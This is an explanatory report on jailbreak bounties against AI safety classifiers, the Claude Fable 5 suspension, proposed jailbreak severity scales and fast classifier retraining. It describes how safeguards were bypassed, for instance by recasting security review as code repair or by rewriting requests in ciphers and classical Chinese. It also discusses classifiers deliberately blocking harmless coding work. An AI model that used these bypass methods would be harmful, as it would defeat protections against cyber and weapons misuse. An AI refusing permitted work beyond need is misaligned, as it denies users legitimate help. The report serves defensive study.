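Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants later did. On 9 February, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Jan Leike of Anthropic had announced the first success but said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic reported one in its final results. Another jailbreak was nearly universal, but its author had to give the model parts of one answer and change the jailbreak substantially for some of the other questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

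Anthropic said the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its normal service, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But criminals have more than a week to find a jailbreak, and some may have stronger motives than prize money.

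The software developer Simon Willison criticised the original bounty for counting only a single universal jailbreak as success. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person would need correct, detailed help with many steps and couldn't check the answers. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. This argument works best for beginners, because a trained chemist who is stuck on one step may need only one answer, which a narrow jailbreak could provide.

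### The result of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system Anthropic had by January 2026 that was both strict enough to test seriously and practical enough to use. A program that needs little computing power checks the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which looks at the question and answer together. The system blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, bounty participants found no attack that got the model to answer all eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

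After 30 hours of work, they found one attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The attack meets that definition, but not the stricter test of all eight questions used for the paper's headline result.

CNAS called this the first time that Anthropic's defences had held out against universal jailbreaks. In fact, the original bounty had also ended without one, and so had the bounty for the two-stage system that came just before the January version. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

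| System | Attempts | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| January 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The January system had the lowest rate of serious finds, but it also faced the fewest attempts. The oldest system in the table failed completely four times in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the January system's 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 complete failures on average, and none about one time in three. The drop in attacks that got answers to more than five questions is stronger evidence. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 of these on average, and one or none only about one time in nine. These calculations treat the attempts as independent,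 which they weren't, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between tests. The January system may well be better, but the absence of complete failures in so few attempts is weak evidence of that.

Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. This is another reason for caution, because the bounty results alone would have suggested that the system had withstood such attacks.

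### How much a clean result rules out

If testers find no universal jailbreak in *n* hours, they can be 95% confident that the average rate of finding one is below about 3/*n* per hour. This standard statistical rule of thumb, called the rule of three, assumes that every hour of testing has the same small chance, *p*, of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in *n* hours is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

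For 1,700 hours, the limit is 3/1,700, or about 0.0018 finds per hour. At that rate, a million hours of equally skilled effort by the public could produce up to about 1,765 finds, many of them probably repeats of the same jailbreak. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but finding nothing in 1,700 hours doesn't show that a million hours would also find nothing.

Assuming equal skill can make the limit too high. Most people use a chatbot for ordinary tasks such as emails or homework, so a million hours of public use contain far fewer hours of attack. Many public attackers paste in prompts that the developer already knows. The developer can also ban these attackers, whereas a bounty participant is allowed to trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

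It can also make the limit too low, because some attackers are better than the testers. The testers applied, were admitted and accepted the terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in an OpenAI bounty who was put off by the NDA. Someone planning to sell a jailbreak to criminals has little reason to join. Real attackers may also share a successful prompt, so one success by a very skilled person can matter more than many failures by others.

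Hours of testing aren't really separate trials either, since ten testers who each give up after ten hours are not equivalent to one who keeps going for 100. The one universal jailbreak that bounty participants found for Anthropic's single-classifier system took 100 hours. If an attack on the January system also needed 100 hours, 1,700 hours of testing would amount to only 17 serious tries. With no successes in 17 tries, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as about one in six.

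### Six hours with GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

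At the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's result, testers would need 567 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's testers took six hours against OpenAI's safeguards. The published results don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, AISI's testers were better, or both.

The subject of the test probably mattered too. Anthropic's testers asked about CBRN weapons, while AISI asked for help with cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The two results also count time differently, since 1,736 hours is the total for everyone in the bounty, including those who made no progress, while six hours is how long one expert team took to succeed.

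Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken every system it had tested, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Safeguards can therefore make attacks require much more effort without making them impossible. Seven hours would discourage most casual users, but not someone prepared to spend months on a serious crime.

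OpenAI searched harder for jailbreaks in its next release. It used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks automatically and planned to continue after launch, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, according to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security vendor.

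### What crowds and specialists each find

Supporters of open testing often argue that the public finds what specialists miss, and there is some evidence for this. In Anthropic's original bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had worked, but a programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's engineers had missed the error, and an outsider exposed it by using the whole system. Crowds also produce a variety of attacks. The 2025 Gray Swan contest gave its organisers thousands of working attacks on 22 models, and many that beat the stronger models also worked on weaker ones.

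But none of these tests gave a crowd and a team of specialists the same model for the same time. In the closest comparison, on Anthropic's two-stage system, the specialists did better. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, while experts with automated tools found more than one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by searching combinations of simple techniques that were already public.

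Specialists also do better when they can see how a system works. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no safeguards, and internal policy documents for tests that year. Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to its classifiers, and the testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them.

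American government testers also found two security flaws in OpenAI's agent that the company's engineers had at first considered useless to an attacker. The testers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. A contest participant who found either flaw alone might not have won a prize.

This kind of access makes the results less applicable to ordinary attackers. A team that can study the classifiers and compare answers with those of an unguarded model should find weaknesses sooner than a criminal with a normal account. Testing by such a team teaches a developer more about what to fix, but less about how long its safeguards would hold against the public.

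## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

After finding a jailbreak, testers have to judge how dangerous it is. In June 2026 the US government considered one jailbreak serious enough to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, while Anthropic considered it minor. There was no agreed scale for settling the disagreement, and Anthropic published a draft of one about three weeks later.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

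Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that blocked much cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* says a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly caused panic in the administration.

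At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, and this directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

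On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

The government explained little in public. According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according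 to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It is unclear from his wording whether officials had changed their minds about the jailbreak or were satisfied with the fix.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit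 demonstration.

Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who had promoted coordinated disclosure at Microsoft and now runs a security company. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as an ordinary repair. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this routine defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

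The three accounts describe the scripts differently. Moussouris described them as tests of patches, Anthropic said one of them demonstrated an exploit, and people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the worry was "proofs of concept", which show that an attack is possible. All three may be describing the same code, because a programmer can test a patch by launching the attack and checking that it fails. The same script may succeed against an unpatched computer.

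Anthropic later listed what Fable 5 should and should not do. It classed repairing known vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other tools can find them too. But it classed exploit development as high-risk work that the model should refuse. Fable 5 may therefore have written something that its safeguards should have blocked, even if any attacker could have got the same code elsewhere. Much of the public argument confused how badly a safeguard failed with how much an attacker gained.

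### An argument about an unpublished report

Hardly anyone arguing about the jailbreak had read Amazon's report. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, but she said the colleagues who signed it with her had not seen the report. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Techzine also called the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

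Outsiders therefore had to decide whom to trust. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, and it had chosen the only independent reader, Moussouris. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The administration described her as a "radical Democrat", which gave the public no information about the jailbreak.

Without the report, the public could not tell how often the technique worked, how much the researchers had to do by hand, or whether the technique would work on harder problems. The vulnerabilities in the report were already known, and Anthropic's tests suggest that weaker models could find them. This is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little help. But the same rephrasing might also have led Fable 5 to a subtle vulnerability that no other public model could find. Anthropic said that the technique had not exposed any of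 Mythos's unique abilities, but outsiders could not check this while the model was offline and the report was private.

The episode also showed that there was no settled procedure. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said it illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic complained that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to step in.

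### How the draft scale works

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, drafted with its Glasswing partners, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It covers only cybersecurity, so graders can't use it for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. The grader scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores to determine its level.

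The grader first measures how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools such as vulnerability scanners, public hacking software and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs expertise to pick out those two, so Anthropic reasons that the jailbreak should get little credit for replacing that expertise.

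Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. An attacker can reuse a broad technique against many victims, and it is more likely to help with every step of an attack.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score very differently on the two. One that takes a prompting expert a week to operate could still produce an exploit that a professional hacker could not have written, while one that needs only a copied sentence might produce advice from a beginner's textbook.

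Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is public, or effectively public, gets the highest score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, gets 0. Techniques that testers can find with standard red-teaming effort score in between (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

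Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, which helps explain why the grader adds the scores. If one jailbreak works on three times as many tasks as another, and three times as many people can use it, it creates roughly nine times as many opportunities for harm. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the levels don't correspond to exact ratios.

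Adding the scores, unlike multiplying them, can produce a high total even when one score is zero. A famous prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot, and that works for every kind of hacking question, would collect points for breadth, ease and discoverability even if all the answers were available from a search engine. To prevent this, Anthropic has the grader stop if the capability gain is 0 and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however popular or simple it is.

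Above zero, a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and nothing on the other measures has the same total as one that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 across the others. The two may call for very different responses, since the first could give an expert a dangerous new tool and the second might give many people a small advantage.

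Partly for cases like this, Anthropic lets the grader raise the calculated level but not lower it. The grader can raise it, for example, when the model has revealed a new, critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or seldom works. The grader can also raise it when attackers could combine the jailbreak with others, or when no fix is likely soon because the jailbreak relies on one of the model's basic abilities. Moussouris believed that nobody could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making Fable 5 worse at repairing code. If the behaviour's capability gain had been above zero, her argument for leaving the model alone would also have supported a higher grade.

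Mitchell reports that one of Anthropic's worked examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, rates CJS-0 because the material comes from common tutorials.

### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how a grade can change over time. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. The US standards agency NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software vulnerabilities (Beraud, 2024, *Log4Shell*).

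In the example, someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have done this in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of computers before their owners knew about the problem, so the capability gain is substantial and the grader goes on to score the other three measures. If someone does the same with a model today, the capability gain is 0 because Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The grader stops and records CJS-0.

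The model does the same thing both times, and Log4Shell is still dangerous to any unpatched computer, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find it. Unlike CVSS, which rates the software vulnerability, CJS rates what the jailbreak adds.

By this logic, Amazon's findings would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were sound and the technique could do no more than the report showed. If the technique could have found vulnerabilities that other models could not, the capability gain would have been higher and the scoring would have continued. A grader therefore has to try a technique on harder tasks than those in the original report, or the grade will cover only what the report demonstrated.

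Because the baseline moves, grades also fall as the rest of the industry advances. When a company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less serious on this scale, because attackers have an alternative. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix this week, but over several years it could hide a growing danger, since every jailbreak might rate CJS-0 while the tools available to criminals kept improving. A grade is hard to interpret later unless it comes with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

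### How publication raises the grade

Under the discoverability rule, a tester's decision to publish a jailbreak can raise its severity score. If a tester spends months finding a technique and tells only the developer, the technique scores 0 for discoverability. If the tester then posts it on Reddit while it still works, it gets full marks, even though neither the model nor the technique has changed. The increase may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

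The rule makes sense as a guide to urgency, because thousands of people can use a public jailbreak at once, which leaves the developer less time to fix it. But it also means that a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as good safeguards. A company whose testers sign NDAs will tend to have lower grades than one with identical safeguards whose testers may publish. If the first company advertises that nobody has found a jailbreak above a certain level, customers may mistake the effect of the NDAs for better safeguards.

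The rule could also distort what researchers do. A researcher who thinks a developer is ignoring their report could force a higher grade by publishing the technique, and the developer could then blame them for making the problem worse. Software vendors and people who found vulnerabilities had much the same dispute in the 1990s.

A score of 0 for confidentiality also rests on the assumption that no one else has the technique. The developer may know that its trusted reporter has kept quiet, but someone else may have found the technique and kept it private.

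The draft also leaves one common case unclear. A technique may be so simple that anyone could stumble on it, but the person who reported it has kept it confidential. It would get full marks for simplicity but 0 for confidentiality. Amazon's technique was arguably like this before the press described it in mid-June. The higher score seems safer, because one person's promise of silence doesn't stop others from trying something obvious.

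Anthropic could reduce these problems by always publishing the four scores next to the level. Readers could then tell whether a jailbreak was rated mild because it gave attackers little help or because few people knew about it.

### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed four for the US government: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality ranges from narrow jailbreaks, to those that work across a single field, to universal ones. Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting content is, and material that people can already get elsewhere counts for little. Diffusion means how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from a single sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

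Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question and answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The CJS scale has no direct counterpart. An agent that keeps working for hours can do far more damage than a chatbot that gives one bad answer, and safeguards that fail on one message may still stop the task later. In tests of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agent tasks, according to CNAS.

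The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, later produced an industry version of the scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the FMF's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has almost the same four measures as Anthropic's draft, each scored from 0 to 3. The three proposals correspond roughly as follows.

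| What the grader asks | CJS draft | CNAS | FMF version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker now do that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How hard is it to obtain? | Discoverability | Part of diffusion | Ease of discovery |
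| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate score | Depth | No separate score |

The FMF groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood, before adding them together. This makes the effect of publication easier to see, because a leak raises the likelihood but does not change the severity. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, so a jailbreak that gives only a small advantage should not reach the top of the scale just because it is popular and easy to use.

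The FMF defines the ends of its scales fairly concretely. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as the same model without safeguards. A scope of 0 means the technique works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it, while a scope of 3 means it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic. Criminals can already hire people to do this, so the capability gain is 0 unless the model does it better than those people can. The FMF stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful and that companies should still deal with it through their normal policies.

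None of the three proposals takes much account of where a model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is a different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. CVSS scores similarly ignore whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US government used them for years to set repair deadlines, but CISA now sets those deadlines with a method that considers more of the circumstances. Anthropic does consider actual use when it decides how to respond. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures at once for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks.

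### Developers as judges of their own failures

Anthropic wrote the CJS draft just after a dispute in which a low grade would have helped it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor that rates its own vulnerabilities. Techzine likewise saw Anthropic as trying to set the rules for the whole industry. Moving the scale to the FMF spreads control among several companies, but Kumari notes in *Explained* that the forum's members include the leading developers, and all of them would prefer low grades.

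A company that grades jailbreaks of its own models has the most room for bias when it scores capability gain. It has to decide which existing tools count as widely available, test them, and judge whether their output is as good as the jailbroken model's. A generous choice at any of these steps can bring the score down to 0, and then the other measures don't affect the grade. The rule against lowering a calculated level does little to prevent this, because a company that wants a low grade can get one by setting the individual scores low.

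Involving the developer still has practical advantages. It can compare a jailbroken answer with the output of the same model without safeguards, which outsiders normally can't do, and it can search its logs for other people who have used the technique. It also has reason to grade honestly for internal use, since a score that understates how serious a jailbreak is will lead its engineers to fix the wrong one first. The conflict of interest is strongest when the company uses the grade to persuade a government or reassure customers.

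CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency make the official assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity. The results would guide the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks or withdrawing the model. Such testing would have answered the main technical question about Fable 5 better than Anthropic's tests alone. But the government was also a party to that dispute, and it imposed the controls without publishing its analysis. An official grade would be no easier to trust if the government kept its reasoning secret.

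CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier was added. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is an opinion of the safeguards as a whole, not a grade for the jailbreak that Amazon found.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a body outside both government and the AI companies, such as OWASP, which has long published guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased in its favour. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and the National Security Agency, so interested parties would still be involved, though none would control it alone.

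A simpler check would work whichever of these bodies is in charge. The developer and at least one outside group could grade the same jailbreak separately, then publish both scores and the tools they compared it with, while keeping the technique private. If they disagreed about capability gain, other researchers could run the named tools on similar problems to see whose score was more accurate. The FMF is taking comments on its version until 21 December and advises companies not to rely on it before then.

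## Turning a reported attack into a fix

Developers can't fix a jailbreak as completely as they can fix some software flaws. A programmer can prevent a buffer overrun by adding a line that checks the length of the data before the program copies it. This stops every attack that relies on the missing check, however the attacker disguises the data. No equivalent check exists for a jailbreak, so the developer can only train the model or a safety classifier on more examples, and some phrasings will still get through.

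Programmers sometimes write incomplete patches too, but they can usually point to the faulty code and explain why the fix works. A developer who retrains a classifier has to test it to find out what changed.

### From a report to a new classifier

The developer starts by reproducing the attack, because one successful prompt doesn't show how often a technique works or which other harmful requests it works on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this check. The system takes a prompt that drew a harmful answer and replaces the harmful question with ten others in turn, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but also flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers therefore suggest using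 it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain classifiers automatically.

The developer then has to choose whether to retrain the model itself or a separate classifier. According to Piet and colleagues, retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that the safety training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, and the developer can replace it without changing the model. Research on quick fixes has therefore concentrated on classifiers.

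A classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn to recognise little else. Shen and colleagues saw something like this in 2023, when random typos made a jailbreak work again after OpenAI seemed to have blocked it. The developer needs to train the classifier on variants that use the same trick with different wording and different harmful questions. The training data also needs harmless requests in the same style, or the classifier may block everything that resembles the attack.

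Before releasing the new classifier, the developer measures how many attacks it misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. The developer also has to check that older attacks still fail, since retraining can weaken existing defences. After release, the developer monitors its logs for altered versions of the attack.

### Making many examples out of a few

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a type of attack after seeing one example of it. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, took six known types, such as writing a request in code or leading up to it over several messages. They gave a language model one successful example of each type and had it write up to 1,000 similar prompts about other harmful subjects. They then used these prompts to retrain a classifier that screened requests to three chat models.

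Attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average after the retraining. Altered versions, such as those using a different cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. The generated prompts accounted for most of the improvement in the later stages. When the researchers retrained on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Simple text-matching rules worked well against the original types of attack but much less well against the altered ones.

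The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger on requests from other sources, because the harmless requests in both the training and the test came from WildChat, the collection of donated conversations. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered, which is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Their method suits attacks that need many exchanges with the model, because the developer has a chance to step in before the attacker finishes.

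These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, but later researchers have developed the same idea. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a commercial safety classifier. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor.

Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. In one case, attackers were rewriting requests in classical Chinese. The system identified the features of that style and applied them to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier would not treat the style itself as dangerous.

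Another part of the system checks the examples and runs each one through the current classifier eight times. It keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. In a test on requests for help with gambling, a classifier trained only on the hard examples missed 10% of the harmful requests and blocked 9% of the harmless ones. Adding some easy examples cut these errors to 1.1% and 1.5%.

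The system then retrains the classifier from scratch on the new examples and everything it has kept from earlier rounds. It scores the new version out of 100 using F1, a measure that falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The new version can go into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise, the system gives the classifier extra training or generates new examples. After two failures, it hands the problem to a person.

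A full round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training, and needs about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training examples handle poorly.

These times don't include the period before anyone notices the attack, which could be much longer than 16 hours. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail were not jailbreaks but harmful subjects, such as gambling, that the classifier had never trained on.

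Faster retraining can also correct a classifier that blocks too much. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. In a test of the new method, the classifier blocked only 1.7% of harmless prompts and caught slightly more of the harmful ones. The final version scored higher than the original on five of six general safety tests and slightly lower on the other, so the updates had not noticeably damaged its ordinary performance.

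Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for human reports. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects prompts unlike those it was trained on. In tests by Ming and colleagues, it never reacted to two of their six threats because those requests looked like ordinary text. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against a program that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The classifier caught an average of 95% of harmful prompts across nine tests, but this training can prepare it only for attacks that the program can invent or imitate.

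### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

A classifier can get worse without anyone changing it, because attackers move on to new prompts. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and set it to block about one in 1,000 harmless prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

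They then retrained the classifier every week on its own decisions. It labelled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and they added those labels to its training data without checking them. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most new prompts were similar enough to older ones that the classifier labeled them correctly and could then learn from the small differences. The method also needed enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month's, the retrained classifier missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even though they allowed it three times as many false positives. With the one-week start, retraining only once a month was hardly better than never retraining.

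The slow change may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they drew ten a day at random, favouring prompts that were popular or gaining votes, and attached different harmful questions to them. The other 900 came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after Piet and colleagues had removed many role-play prompts that worked for only one purpose. The classifier therefore saw many of the same prompts repeatedly, and nobody was adapting them to get past it.

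The classifier did far worse on completely different attacks. The researchers tested it on two automated methods that search for text to attach to a harmful question, and counted only the attacks that produced harmful answers. It caught 14% of the attacks from one method and 10% from the other. The system that swaps in new harmful questions caught 79% and 51%, because it checks what a prompt does instead of how it is written. Regular retraining can keep up with gradual changes, but a developer needs another way to notice a new kind of attack.

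### Fable 5 and the safety margin

After Amazon's report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the few answers that still got through might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

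The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new technique aimed at the same information. Even a 1% failure rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic might notice an account that kept triggering the classifier.

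The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the additional false alarms.

Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only these low-risk requests, though a more serious jailbreak could still get through to dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, and it says the classifiers still block a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

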